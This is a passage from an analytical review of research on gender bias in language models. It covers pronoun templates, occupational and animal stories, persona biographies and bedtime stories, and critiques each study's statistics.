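But the base rate in this calculation comes from labour statistics, and GPT-2's own base rate probably favoured men. In *Using Natural Sentences for Understanding Biases in Language Models*, Alnegheimish, Guo and Sun (2022) tested how four sizes of GPT-2 began a text without a prompt. In all four, male pronouns were the most likely to come first and female pronouns the least likely. A base rate like that would lower women's share of every job in the generated text. Kirk and colleagues' result means that jobs and gender were more loosely linked in GPT-2's text than in the labour market, but a GPT-2 text about a plumber was not necessarily more likely than a real plumbing firm to include a woman.

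Even with the right base rates, the conversion is approximate. Bayes' rule assumes that all the probabilities describe one set of workers, but the probabilities a model gives after "The woman works as a" and after "The nurse was a" need not be consistent with each other.

### What the sentence itself contributes

Fixed openings make it easy to compare jobs. If only the job changes between sentences, any difference between the results for "nurse" and "surgeon" comes from that word. The overall balance between women and men is less reliable, because the rest of the sentence may itself favour one gender.

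To test for this, Alnegheimish and colleagues compared the probabilities of "he" and "she" as the next word after 17 templates such as "The metalsmith said that". When they replaced the job with "person", 56% to 77% of the gap remained, depending on the model's size. Most of what looked like bias about occupations was thus a general preference for "he". The 83% for GPT-3 may partly reflect a similar preference.

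They also tested whether the templates' artificial style exaggerates bias. They collected sentences about 893 professions from Wikipedia, shortened them and added a word that a pronoun could follow, as in "A silversmith is a person who crafts objects from silver where". The average gap between "he" and "she" was 0.14 to 0.18 with the templates and only 0.04 to 0.06 with these longer sentences.

That is a large drop, but it is weaker evidence against templates than it seems. The gap is a difference between two raw probabilities, so it shrinks whenever the model is less likely to write a pronoun at all. For example, the gap was 0.132 after the template "The [job] slept because" and 0.006 after "The [job] wanted that", although "he" was about 1.9 times as likely as "she" in the first case and 2.0 times in the second. The Wikipedia sentences are also edited definitions of professions, which hardly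 resemble a text about a particular silversmith. Alnegheimish and colleagues decline to call either kind of prompt more accurate, but their experiment shows that the measured size of the bias depends heavily on the prompt sentence.

*Evaluating Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2024) later found a similar pattern when it compared several ways of prompting four models, including GPT-4. It found that the prompting method changed the gender distribution more than the choice of model did. Sentence completion followed US employment figures most closely, while requests for names gave a more even split.

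A prompt's wording can also make it obvious that the prompt is a test of gender bias. *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task* (Gao and Kreiss, 2025) tested six open models on several versions of the same prompt, some of which mentioned gender or added an explicit instruction. In most of the models, switching versions moved, on average, about half of the probability from one pronoun to another. Versions that looked more like a test made "they" more likely and "he" less likely. The prompts described people by physical traits, such as long hair, so the size of the effect may differ for occupations. If the effect does carry over to occupations, an obvious test will make a model look more neutral than it is in ordinary use.

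Another problem with forcing a single word is that few sentences continue with "he" or "she" after an opening such as "accountant is", which Lum and colleagues used in their short tests. The test rescales the tiny probabilities of these words to add up to one, which can make a very small difference look like a strong preference. This may partly explain why the short tests were a poor guide to longer texts.

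Longer texts also mention other people before and after the worker. Kumar, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Failure of contextual invariance in large language models*, examined how one of these people can affect a model's choice of pronoun. Five open models filled a blank with a male or female pronoun in 360 sentences, such as one in which a mechanic tells a customer that "he" or "she" has finished a repair. For four of the models, the choices correlated with people's ratings of how feminine each role is. Kumar and colleagues then added a sentence in front that mentioned the same two people but gave a pronoun only to the one the blank did not refer to. In the repair example, the mechanic might tell the customer's story with "her car" or "his car" in a sentence saying that the car would be ready in the morning.

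The customer's gender doesn't indicate the mechanic's, but the models tended to give the mechanic the same gender, and the correlation with stereotypes disappeared in nearly every case. Unrelated sentences without pronouns had much less effect. About half of the roles were not occupations, and a forced choice between two pronouns is very different from writing a story. But stories contain many pronouns for other people, so a surgeon's gender in a story may depend partly on the patient's.

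### Results on newer models

Researchers still use fixed openings because they make it easy to compare many models. The *Gender Inclusivity Fairness Index (GIFI)* gave 22 models sentences such as "My friend is a doctor", covering 40 male-dominated and 40 female-dominated jobs, and counted the pronouns in the continuations. Claude 4 Sonnet, released by Anthropic in 2025, used "she" 72% of the time, "he" 26% and "they" 2%. Several other models also favoured "she", which is consistent with the shift towards female characters in longer texts.

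"They" rarely exceeded 10% in any model, and no model used neopronouns. Stating an occupation seems to make "they" less likely. When the sentence gave a friend of unknown gender a hobby or a personality trait instead, Claude 4 Sonnet used "they" roughly 30% of the time.

These percentages pool all 80 jobs, so opposite leanings in different jobs can cancel out. The index also includes a fairness score that avoids this problem because it is calculated job by job. But a perfect score requires equal use of every pronoun it counts, including eight newer ones, so a model that split each job evenly between "he" and "she" would score only about 0.6 out of 1. The score leaves out "they" on the grounds that most models use it very often, which seems inconsistent with how rarely it appeared in the occupational results.

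A model's general preference for one pronoun can hide any effect of the job. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) lists the pronoun that each of ten models preferred for various occupations. One model preferred "he" for accountants, managers, librarians and teachers, and another preferred "she" for all four. A third preferred "they" for accountants and managers but "she" for librarians and teachers, so it departed from its neutral default for the jobs stereotyped as female. The list does not show how probable the other pronouns were, so a model that prefers "he" for every job may still give "she" a much higher probability for librarians than for accountants.

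Recent gender-to-job results are also mixed. *Exposing the Unsaid* (2026) had the base model Apertus-8B complete sentences about what a named graduate "wants to become". Female names often led to "nurse" and "teacher", and male names to "soccer player" and "musician". But "lawyer" was associated more with female names than with male names, by 60.2% to 39.8%.

Casula, Vecellio Salto and colleagues (2025), in *Job Unfair*, used openings that state both a person's gender and their job, such as "they are a kitchen helper and they are". This design can show whether a model's completion keeps the person described in the opening, but not which gender the model would produce if none were given. Nine open models completed such sentences in English and Italian, and two annotators labelled 4,500 of the results.

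In English, the models changed the person's gender in 0.33% of completions. In Italian, where most job titles have masculine and feminine forms, they did so in 36.6%. They never changed the gender of a masculine subject, and most changes were from feminine or neutral to masculine. Masculine, feminine and neutral subjects each made up a third of the sample, so the models changed the gender of about 55% of the feminine and neutral subjects in Italian. Some of these changes probably occurred because Italian neutral forms, such as "avvocat*" for a lawyer, are less established than English "they".

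The models sometimes took an Italian job title to mean an object, an abstract entity or the profession as a whole, rather than a person. These misreadings made up 28% of completions for feminine titles, 27% for neutral ones and 8% for masculine ones. Casula and colleagues suggest that feminine titles are often misread because some are uncommon and some share their endings with names for tools and machines. The rate was much lower in English, at most 1% for women and men and about 6% for "they".

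The stated gender also affected what the models wrote about the job. Casula and colleagues removed the prompts and grouped the remaining text by similarity of meaning. Completions about the same job ended up in the same group only 55% of the time, and descriptions of related jobs were much more similar when the stated gender was the same than when it differed. This separation by gender was weaker in the post-trained models than in the base models.

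Newer models may score too well on common bias tests for the results to be informative. Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues (2026) report that recent models have saturated well-known bias benchmarks, most of which use templated sentences or ask a model to recognise a stereotype. They instead used open-ended stories, in which the model has to invent the people.

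## Experiments with open-ended stories

Sentence completions from GPT-2 and GPT-3 had mostly favoured men. When researchers asked chat assistants for whole stories about people at work, most of the characters were women. The jobs still given to men were largely stereotypically male ones.

### Stories from early chat assistants

Spillner (2024), in *Unexpected Gender Stereotypes in AI-generated Stories*, asked GPT-3.5 for a story about a day in the life of someone in each of 66 professions, about 30 times per profession. Women made up 66% of the main characters, even though published ratings class half of these professions as typically male and half as typically female. A model that either matched the ratings or ignored stereotypes would have written about roughly as many women as men.

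In 28 of the 33 typically female professions, every main character was a woman. The typically male professions varied much more.

| Result for typically male professions | Men's share of characters | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly men | Higher than the ratings suggest | Butcher, carpenter, coach, computer programmer |
| Close to even | About 40% to 60% | Banker, chef, pilot, professor |
| Mostly women | 20% or less | Astronaut, attorney, doctor, research scientist |

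Women made up 97% of the doctors. Spillner notes that the professions that stayed male tend to be manual or of lower status, while those that became mostly female tend to be prestigious and common in fiction. The pattern doesn't always hold, since computer programmers stayed male and tattooists were mostly women.

The health care stories that Menz and colleagues collected cover only three jobs. The table gives the percentage of women.

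| Job | GPT-3.5 | Gemini Pro | Llama 2 | GPT-4 | US workforce |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse | 100 | 100 | 100 | 98 | 88 |
| Doctor | 50 | 68 | 79 | 84 | 39 |
| Surgeon | 36 | 64 | 59 | 80 | 18 |

In all three jobs, the share of women was higher in every model's stories than in the workforce. The order of the jobs by women's share was the same as in the workforce for every model, but the gaps between jobs were very different. Women's share is 21 percentage points higher among doctors than among surgeons in the workforce, but was only four points higher in GPT-4's stories.

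GPT-3.5's doctors were women in 97% of Spillner's stories but 50% of those that Menz and colleagues collected. The difference is too large to be due to chance. Spillner used a later version of the model, asked for a day in the life of a doctor, and received stories of about 390 words, while Menz and colleagues used many differently worded prompts asking for 100 words. Neither study can show which of these differences mattered, but a single figure for GPT-3.5's doctors would be misleading.

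Most of the adjectives in Menz and colleagues' 43,200 further prompts described high or low levels of the Big Five, a standard set of personality dimensions. Words for low conscientiousness or low openness reduced the share of women among the doctors and surgeons, much as "arrogant" did. When the prompt called them "incompetent" or "procrastinative", fewer than 12% were women, except among GPT-4's doctors, of whom 31% were. When it called them "unimaginative" or "uninquisitive", fewer than 13% were women. Words for high rank also reduced the share of women among Gemini Pro's doctors, but Menz and colleagues report no such drop for GPT-4.

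The nurses remained at least 92% women whatever the adjectives, whereas unpleasant surgeons usually became men. The high initial share of women doesn't fully explain why the nurses changed so little. In GPT-4, the words for low agreeableness, such as "arrogant", cut the odds of a female doctor by a factor of at least 38. The same cut would have taken the nurses from 98% women to about 56%.

### More women in the same order

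Chen and colleagues found a similar excess of women across their 106 occupations and ten models from OpenAI, Google and Meta. Women made up roughly 65% to 80% of the characters, depending on the model. Across the ten models, women were the main character in at least 80% of stories for 35 occupations, while men reached that share for only five.

The figure of 35 probably counts only occupations in which all the models agreed, because each model must have had more. In every model, the median share of men was below 20%, so women made up over 80% of the characters in at least 53 of the 106 occupations. The median share of men in the US workforce is 47.3%. Some occupations that people consider neutral or slightly male, such as lawyer, became mostly female.

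The next table gives each model's average deviation from the workforce and how closely its order of occupations matches each reference, measured by Kendall's tau.

| Model | Men's share minus workforce share (points) | Tau with labour statistics | Tau with stereotype ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | −14.0 | 0.66 | 0.74 |
| Gemma 2 27B | −17.2 | 0.62 | 0.72 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | −17.5 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
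| GPT-4o | −19.0 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −19.5 | 0.54 | 0.64 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −20.0 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| GPT-4o mini | −21.8 | 0.59 | 0.67 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | −22.5 | 0.55 | 0.64 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −28.4 | 0.61 | 0.69 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B | −29.2 | 0.56 | 0.64 |

The models with the most women do not have the weakest stereotypes. Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B has the largest excess of women, but its order follows the ratings as closely as that of Gemini 2.0 Flash, whose excess is a third smaller.

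The models' order of occupations matches the ratings only modestly better than it matches the labour statistics, with an average tau of 0.65 against 0.56. Leaving ties aside, the models put about 82% of pairs of occupations in the same order as the ratings, and about 78% in the same order as the statistics. The pronoun test in *Gender bias and stereotypes in Large Language Models* gave a similar result in 2023, with the models' choices closer to people's perceptions of jobs than to official figures.

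A model can produce an excess of women and still follow a stereotyped order, because it can raise the share of women in every job without changing which jobs have the most. Suppose the odds of a female character become six times as high in every occupation. A job with 40% women starts with odds of 40 to 60, or 0.67 women for each man. Six times that is 4 women for each man, or 80% women.

| Invented occupation | Women before | Women after |
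|---|---|---|
| A | 3% | 16% |
| B | 20% | 60% |
| C | 40% | 80% |
| D | 60% | 90% |
| E | 90% | 98% |

The jobs are in the same order before and after. The share of women rises most in jobs near the middle, so two more of them reach 80%, while occupation A remains overwhelmingly male. Chen and colleagues found a similar pattern, with women dominating many occupations and men still dominating a few. Gadhia and colleagues found more women than in the 2025 labour statistics in all but the most male-dominated jobs, and carpenters and mechanics were still the least likely to be women. Mickel and colleagues also found more women than in labour data.

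Real models do not multiply the odds equally in every job, so the order of the jobs is similar but not identical. In Spillner's stories, for example, doctors were women more often than bookkeepers were, although people see bookkeeping as the more female job. The change also runs mostly in one direction. The stories include many female lawyers and scientists but hardly any male nurses or hairdressers, which strengthens the stereotype about who does "women's work".

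### What traits and endings change

Traits and plots can also affect who appears when the prompt names no job. *Investigating Gender Bias in LLM-Generated Stories via Psychological Stereotypes* (Masoudian, Escobedo and colleagues, 2025) tests this with StereoBias-Stories, a collection of about 148,000 very short stories in words that a three-year-old would understand. Some prompts asked only for a story. Others added one, two or six attributes from a list of 25 traits, such as "caring" or "reckless", and three endings (happy, neutral and bad). Drawing on the psychological literature, Masoudian and colleagues classified 12 of these 28 attributes as associated with men and 12 as associated with women.

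The stories came from GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and three sizes of a DeepSeek-R1 model. Masoudian and colleagues counted every gendered word and name in each story, then subtracted the female share from the male share. The resulting gap is 0 for an even split and 1 if all the gendered words are male. The measure covers everyone in the story, so a story about a girl with a father and two brothers could count as "male".

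Without attributes, four of the five models favoured male words. GPT-4o had a gap of 0.43, meaning about 72% of its gendered words were male. With one attribute, its gap fell to 0.28, or 64% male. The gap also fell in the other three models that had favoured male words. Masoudian and colleagues conclude that adding an attribute reduces bias regardless of the attribute's stereotype.

Masoudian and colleagues told the model that the story "should be about humans" only in the prompts with attributes, and they did not test that phrase separately. The phrase alone could have narrowed the gap if the models mostly make animals male, since stories for small children often feature animals.

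Comparing male-typed with female-typed attributes avoids this problem, because both kinds of prompt contained the phrase. In GPT-4o's stories, the male share of gendered words was about 15 percentage points higher when the attribute was male-typed than when it was female-typed. The difference was 18 points for the largest DeepSeek model, 9 to 10 for GPT-4o mini and the mid-sized DeepSeek model, and under 2 for the smallest DeepSeek model. But the smallest model was also the worst at expressing the requested attribute, which may explain its small difference.

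The exact sizes of the gaps are uncertain because some of the published averages are hard to reconcile. For GPT-4o mini, the average gap over all stories with one attribute is 0.28. The separate results imply higher averages for both groups of attributes, about 0.34 for female-typed ones and 0.52 for male-typed ones, and only four of the 28 attributes belong to neither group.

A character's gender depends on whether a trait is pleasant as well as on which gender people associate with it. When a prompt combined two male-typed traits, unpleasant ones such as "aggressive" and "tyrannical" moved the gap toward men by 0.25 on average, and pleasant ones such as "leadership" moved it toward women by 0.10. Masoudian and colleagues link this to the "women-are-wonderful" effect, a finding in psychology that people tend to attribute more positive qualities to women. The effect would also fit the finding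 that arrogant surgeons were nearly all men. Gossiping is an exception, since it is unpleasant but made most of the stories more female.

*Personality Shapes Gender Bias in Persona-Conditioned LLM Narratives Across English and Hindi* (Kumar, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) similarly found more gender-stereotyped wording when personas had traits such as narcissism. But most of its prompts stated the person's gender, so the result does not show what kind of person a model would invent when the gender is unspecified.

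Of these tests, the ones on endings are the most similar to a goal-conditioned prompt. For each attribute, Masoudian and colleagues report how often stories with that attribute differed in the expected direction from the same model's average without attributes. They expected more men in stories with bad endings and more women in stories with happy endings. The table converts both results into the share of stories that were more male than the model's average without attributes.

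| Model | Bad ending | Happy ending |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84% | 38% |
| GPT-4o mini | 83% | 57% |
| DeepSeek-R1 70B | 76% | 41% |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 67% | 60% |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | 68% | 60% |

These figures are best compared with each other, not with 50%. If 72% of a model's stories were entirely male and the rest entirely female, 72% would be more male than the model's average even without a requested ending. In all five models, the share of stories more male than average was higher for bad endings than for happy ones. For the two smaller DeepSeek models, the difference is only seven or eight percentage points, which could be chance if it rests on only the roughly 230 stories that each model wrote for each ending.

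Asking for an unhappy ending can therefore change the gender balance even though the request does not mention gender. The word counts cannot show whether the additional men suffer the bad ending, cause it or just appear in the story. The prompts also named no jobs. An unhappy ending might make a surgeon more likely to be a man, but testing this would require a prompt that specifies both the job and the ending.

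### Animal characters and neutral pronouns

Language models wrote almost no female characters in stories about animals. In *Neutrality Bites*, six models were given a line in which an animal says it must go somewhere, such as a river or a kitchen, and continued it in up to three sentences. The animal was a bear, bird, cat, dog, mouse, pig or rabbit. Across the 23,800 stories, 40.6% of the animals were masculine and 2.2% were feminine. The models called 38.2% of them "it" or, very rarely, "they", and used no pronoun for the other 19%.

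For comparison, 1,327 readers of the online magazine *The Pudding* had completed almost the same line. The last column of the table leaves out the animals without a gender.

| Writer | Neutral or no pronoun | Masculine | Feminine | Feminine share of gendered animals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 | 85.3% | 11.5% | 3.2% | 22% |
| Mistral Medium | 71.9% | 27.9% | 0.2% | 1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.0% | 34.3% | 3.8% | 10% |
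| GPT-4o | 57.0% | 40.2% | 2.8% | 7% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 35.6% | 62.7% | 1.7% | 3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 33.0% | 65.2% | 1.8% | 3% |
| Human readers | 46.7% | 39.8% | 13.4% | 25% |

*Neutrality Bites* argues that models which favour neutral language to avoid bias may erase women. Neutral animals have no stated gender and most of the others are male, so a child reading these stories would meet many male characters and almost no female ones.

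The data support only part of this argument. If neutrality were the main cause, the most neutral models should have the fewest feminine animals. Mistral Medium fits this pattern, since it is very neutral and has hardly any feminine animals. But OLMo 3, the most neutral model, has the second-highest feminine share, above that of GPT-5.1, the least neutral. The six models show no clear relationship between neutrality and feminine share, and six are too few to establish one.

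Comparing the models with human writers gives a better estimate of how much neutrality reduces the share of feminine animals. The readers' animals all went to the river, so the fair comparison is with the models' river stories. In those stories, 2.8% of the animals were feminine, compared with 13.4% of the readers' animals, while 31.6% were masculine and 65.6% were neutral or had no pronoun. The models also wrote fewer masculine animals than the readers did. If the models had gendered the same 34.4% of animals but split them between feminine and masculine as the readers did, 8.7% of all animals would have been feminine. By this estimate, extra neutrality explains the fall from 13.4% to 8.7%, and a stronger preference for males among the gendered animals explains the larger fall from 8.7% to 2.8%.

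This calculation assumes that neutral pronouns replace "she" and "he" at the same rate, and the results for cats suggest they may not. Readers made cats feminine more often than any other animal. Cats were also one of the two animals that the models most often left neutral, in 88.6% of river stories, compared with 52.7% for the readers. GPT-5.1 made more than 77% of its dogs, bears, pigs, rabbits and mice masculine but left 78.3% of its cats without a gender. If models avoid gender mainly where they might otherwise write "she", neutral pronouns remove more females than estimated. An experiment could test this by making the models choose "she" or "he" for every animal.

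The setting made little difference. Even in kitchens, a stereotypically female place, only 1.8% of the animals were feminine, a smaller share than at the river.

### Why people and animals give opposite results

GPT-4o appears in all three kinds of experiment. Its characters were mostly women when Chen and colleagues named an occupation, but its gendered words in the simple children's stories were mostly male, and nearly all its gendered animals were masculine. Several explanations are possible, but these studies tested none of them.

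*Neutrality Bites* suggests that developers have adjusted their models for stories about people in jobs, such as doctors and flight attendants, but not for stories about talking animals. Stories about women in male-dominated professions are a well-known test of bias, so developers could have trained models on examples of them. The study has no evidence of what the developers did.

The difference may also come from human fiction. *Neutrality Bites* cites research on twentieth-century children's books in which the representation of female human characters improved steadily while that of female animals did not. A model that learned from such books could reproduce the difference without any deliberate adjustment. But this would not explain why the models wrote even fewer feminine animals than the human readers did.

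The prompts may also contribute. Chen and colleagues' prompt required a full name, whereas the animal prompt called the character "the bear" and allowed only three sentences, so the model could leave the bear unnamed or call it "it". This could explain why so many animals have no gender, but not why nearly all those with a gender are male.

A character does not seem likely to be female just because it is human. The one-attribute prompts in StereoBias-Stories asked for stories about humans, and 64% of GPT-4o's gendered words were still male. Those stories differ from the occupational ones in at least three ways that could matter: they name no job, they are for very young children, and the count includes minor characters. A direct test would keep the line from the animal study and replace "the bear" with "the baker" or "the girl's neighbour". *Neutrality Bites* acknowledges that it did not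 compare animals with human characters in this way.

### Other languages and newer models

The excess of women in English stories does not appear in every language. In *Beyond Surface Cues*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models for stories and news reports about people in 18 occupations in English, French and Chinese. The French texts came from only nine of the models. They measured women's average lead over men and the lead of the expected gender, a version of Lum and colleagues' stereotype score.

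In French stories, men were more common than women by over 40 percentage points. The expected gender was more common by 10 to 40 points in English stories, and by 20 to 70 points in Chinese across stories, news and a multiple-choice task. Human raters agreed with the automatic gender labels in 91% of English cases but only about 82% of French and Chinese ones, so the French and Chinese results are less certain.

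French grammar may account for some of the men. Most French job titles have a masculine form that writers also use when the person's gender is unknown, so a prompt can unintentionally suggest a man. Grammar cannot easily explain the whole result, because the French news reports about the same occupations featured women more often than men.

In English news reports, women led by more than 60 points and the stereotype score was close to zero. This score does not mean that the reports were balanced. A model that wrote only about women would also score close to zero, because the eight typically female occupations would raise the score and the ten typically male ones would lower it. The result does suggest that the stereotyped order of occupations found in stories nearly disappeared in English news, so it may not hold for every kind of text.

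In *LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male*, Kazemi, Popli and colleagues (2026) compared models' answers about gender roles with the gender of the people they write about. They first surveyed 695 people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria about who usually performs 22 roles (12 occupations and ten domestic tasks). They then asked eight models the same question and prompted them to write scripts, podcasts and other media about a person in each role. The prompts were in English, Hindi, Swahili, Hausa and Yoruba.

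When asked directly, the models mostly agreed with the people surveyed, but the media they generated shifted toward men by 0.72 on a scale from −2 (men) to +2 (women). The shift was significant in Hindi, Swahili and Yoruba. It was much smaller and not significant when the prompts for India, Kenya and Nigeria were in English, so an English-only test would have missed it.

A shift toward men does not necessarily mean that most characters are men, because the stories are compared with the model's own direct answers. Suppose a model answers that women most often do the cooking, which scores +1, and then writes about 60 women and 40 men who cook. The stories average +0.4, a shift of 0.6 toward men, although most of the cooks are women and the stories are less stereotyped than the answer. Some of the shift could be of this kind, since ten of the 22 roles are domestic tasks. However, Kazemi and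 colleagues report that the male share in the generated media approached the roughly 75% that researchers have found in film and television.

Grammar explains at most part of the shift here too. Hindi verbs and adjectives often mark gender, and a model could use masculine forms by default. But the shift was also significant in Swahili and Yoruba, whose pronouns do not distinguish women from men. Training text in these languages may also be more male-dominated, which could contribute to the shift, but the study did not test this.

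Most evidence on other languages comes from shorter tests. *Probing Gender Bias in Multilingual LLMs* (2025) used sentence templates in Persian and found larger gender disparities than in English for four models, including in professions.

No audit of invented characters appears to have covered models released in 2026. The newest OpenAI model in both the animal stories and the study by Kazemi and colleagues is GPT-5.1, from late 2025. Results for older models do not reliably predict results for newer ones. GPT-4 wrote more female surgeons than GPT-3.5, but GPT-5.1 made more of its animals masculine than GPT-4o did.

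## How generated women and men are described

A model could make half of its software engineers women but still describe the men programming and the women doing outreach. Counting the women and men would not reveal this difference, so researchers compare the words a model uses for women and for men in the same job.

Mickel and colleagues counted the people that the models generated and compared their descriptions. They asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 70B for personas and biographies of people in 63 occupations. Each prompt had one version that left the gender open and others that specified a woman, a man or a non-binary person.

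### Counts in 63 occupations

Mickel and colleagues counted people by gender in texts generated from the open prompts, collecting 100 texts per prompt for each occupation. Women outnumbered men in most occupations, and their share usually exceeded their share of the 2024 US workforce, in both male-dominated and female-dominated jobs. GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 wrote about more women than GPT-3.5 did, except in blue-collar jobs such as plumber, carpenter and janitor, where the share of women hardly changed. GPT-4o-mini also wrote about some explicitly non-binary people, but they appeared in more than 1.6% of the texts for only 12 occupations.

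The published standard errors for these shares are all below 0.3 percentage points, which is too small for about 200 texts per occupation. At a share near 50%, the standard error should be about 3.5 points. The published values fit a calculation that divides the standard deviation by the number of texts instead of its square root. The excess of women is large and widespread enough to hold up with the larger standard errors, but a gap of a few points between two occupations could be chance.

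### Finding the distinguishing words

To compare how women and men were described, Mickel and colleagues repeated the open prompts until they had 100 texts about each gender for each occupation and prompt, which took about 1,000 texts on average. They left out occupations in which either gender made up less than 10% of a model's texts. This left fewer than 36 of the 63 occupations for each model, so the language results do not cover the jobs with the most uneven gender splits, such as nurse and plumber.

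They then looked for words that were unusually common in the texts about one gender, taking each occupation separately. If they had pooled all the jobs, "hospital" might have stood out for women just because more of the doctors were women. For each word, they calculated

z = (log odds of the word in texts about women − log odds in texts about men) / standard error

and counted the word as distinguishing if z was at least 1.96 in either direction. Suppose "empathy" appears 60 times in 20,000 words about women and 20 times in 20,000 words about men. The difference in log odds is about 1.10 and its standard error is about 0.26, so z is 4.3 and the word counts. With 6 and 2 appearances the ratio is the same, but z falls to about 1.3 and the word does not count.

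The full method also adds background word counts to both sides, 85% from a general collection of English and 15% from the generated texts. This keeps common words such as "the" from standing out because of small chance differences.

### Comparing them with texts about a stated gender

Some words could appear in a list of distinguishing words by chance, whatever the threshold. Mickel and colleagues therefore repeated the procedure on texts whose prompts stated a gender, then tested whether the new lists resembled the original ones. If the model describes women similarly whether or not the prompt specifies their gender, the original list for women should be closer to the new list for women than to the new list for men.

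To measure closeness, they used word embeddings, which place words with similar uses near each other. For every word in one list, they found the nearest word in the other and averaged the distances:

CH(C, T) = (1/|C|) Σ min d(c, t), summing over the words c in list C and taking the nearest word t in list T

The Subset Representational Bias Score for a list S is the difference between two such averages:

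SRB(S) = CH(S, stated women) − CH(S, stated men)

A negative score means the words are closer to those for stated women, and a positive score means they are closer to those for stated men. The next table gives a worked example using an invented list of three words from texts about female engineers.

| Word | Distance to nearest word for stated women | Distance to nearest word for stated men |
|---|---|---|
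| "diversity" | 0.00 | 0.60 |
| "mentor" | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| "technical" | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Mean | 0.27 | 0.40 |

The score is 0.27 − 0.40 = −0.13, so the list leans toward stated women even though "technical" leans the other way.

All three models described women and men differently even when the prompt did not specify a gender. Their lists for women were more similar to those produced when the prompt specified a woman than to those produced when it specified a man, and the reverse was true for men. The gap between women's and men's scores was far too large to be due to chance.

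The score has two weaknesses. Mickel and colleagues report removing pronouns before this comparison, but they don't report removing first names or words such as "female", which appear in their lists for software engineers. "Alice" is probably closer to other women's names than to men's, so names could make the scores differ even if the descriptions were the same. The score also doesn't account for how often each word appears, so it can show that the differences have a consistent direction, but not how much a typical woman's biography differs from a typical man's.

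### Advocates and gamers

Mickel and colleagues took the distinguishing words from all the jobs and models, removed the names, and sorted the rest into 1,500 groups of similar meaning. In 1,346 of these groups, the words were at least 50% more common for one gender. A high count was to be expected, because every word had been selected for differing between women and men. The 30 lopsided groups that recurred in at least three occupations in every model are better evidence.

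Most of the 30 groups were linked to women, including groups of words about empathy, yoga, passion, inspiration, awards, diversity and advocacy. One of the groups linked to men contained "sports" and "basketball". Another group linked to women contained "woman" and "female", but no matching group for "man" and "male" met the criteria. This difference fits the linguistic idea of markedness, that people mention a person's gender more often when it is not the assumed default.

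The published lists for software engineers give a fuller picture. They combine texts with and without a stated gender.

| Model | Words for women | Words for men |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | diversity, barriers, yoga, inspire | video, games, programming, technical |
| GPT-4o-mini | diversity, advocacy, resilience, PhD | gaming, code, startup, fitness |
| Llama 3.1 | inclusion, nonprofit, Stanford, meditation | code, guitar, introverted, hoodies |

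The women's lists include elite universities, doctorates and awards, so the women are not simply less accomplished. The men's lists contain more about the daily work of programming and more about games. The models described non-binary software engineers only when asked to, and the distinguishing words for them included "activism", "empathy" and "painting".

In the first version of their paper, Mickel and colleagues found that words about family distinguished men more often than women, contrary to a common stereotype.

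The scores for both genders moved further from zero between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini, so the women and men the newer model generated when the prompt didn't specify a gender were more like those it generated when the prompt did. Mickel and colleagues report increases of 100% for software engineers, cooks and chefs. Percentages can exaggerate such changes, because a small change can double a score that starts near zero. The evidence is modest, since the average change only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.034 for women and 0.037 for men) and the comparison covers two models from one company.

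Mickel and colleagues conclude that writing about more women can spread stereotypes. If 30% of the female doctors a model writes about are advocates for diversity, doubling the number of female doctors doubles both the number who are advocates and the number who are not. Whether readers come away with a more stereotyped view therefore depends on what the new texts replace.

### Stories for daughters and sons

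Muthukumarana and colleagues asked 16 models, including versions of GPT, Claude, Gemma and Llama, to write bedtime stories of 100 to 200 words. The prompts varied the narrator (12 roles, such as mother or teacher), the family's country of origin (35 countries) and whether the story was for a daughter or a son. Prompts for daughters and sons were otherwise identical. Each model wrote five stories for each combination, and 62,873 stories remained after the researchers removed refusals and failed outputs.

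The word counts use published psychological dictionaries. "Agency" words concern pursuing goals and taking action, and "communion" words concern relationships and care for others. The table gives the rates per 1,000 words, with a percentage difference adjusted for model, country and narrator.

| Kind of word | For daughters | For sons | Difference for sons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | 32.1 | 34.9 | +8.5% |
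| Communion | 49.3 | 46.0 | −6.7% |
| High assertiveness | 16.5 | 19.6 | +18.9% |
| High ability | 21.1 | 23.8 | +13.0% |
| High sociability | 37.8 | 32.3 | −14.4% |
| High morality | 30.7 | 31.2 | +1.7% |
| Family | 5.0 | 4.8 | −3.7% |

Career words were more than twice as common for sons, but there were only 320 of them in the entire collection.

These differences are small but consistent. A 150-word story contains about 5.2 agency words when told to a son and about 4.8 when told to a daughter, while the daughter's story contains half a communion word more on average. A parent could not notice this in one story. But the direction was the same for all 12 narrators and all 35 countries, so the difference would add up for a child who heard hundreds of these stories.

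Overall, the ratio of agency to communion words was 16% higher for sons than for daughters, but the difference varied by model. It was largest for Claude Sonnet 4.6, at about 50%, and too small to distinguish from zero for Mistral 7B. GPT-4.1 used about as many agency words for sons as for daughters but fewer communion words for sons.

The word counts cover everyone in a story, and the main character may not be the same gender as the child who hears it. If models tend to write about girls for daughters and boys for sons, the difference in word counts may come from how they portray girls and boys. If the main characters are similar for both, the difference must come from the plots that models generate for each listener. Comparing stories for daughters and sons that have the same main character would separate these explanations.

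Three people also compared 50 pairs of stories, each with one story for a daughter and one for a son. They agreed fairly well, but their judgements matched the word counts only for communion (a correlation of 0.67). For agency, the measured correlation was 0.25, and the true value could be zero, so the extra agency words for sons may not make the characters seem more active to a reader. Muthukumarana and colleagues therefore treat their main results as differences in vocabulary, not direct measures of what the characters do.

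They also looked for a cause in the internal activity of one small model, Llama 3.2 3B. A classifier could identify the child's gender from this activity with at least 99.75% accuracy. But when they swapped the activity between the daughter and son prompts, at one position in each of three layers, the rates of agency and communion words changed no more reliably than after a random disturbance. The experiment therefore did not show where or how the gender information affected the story.

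### Personas in English and Hindi

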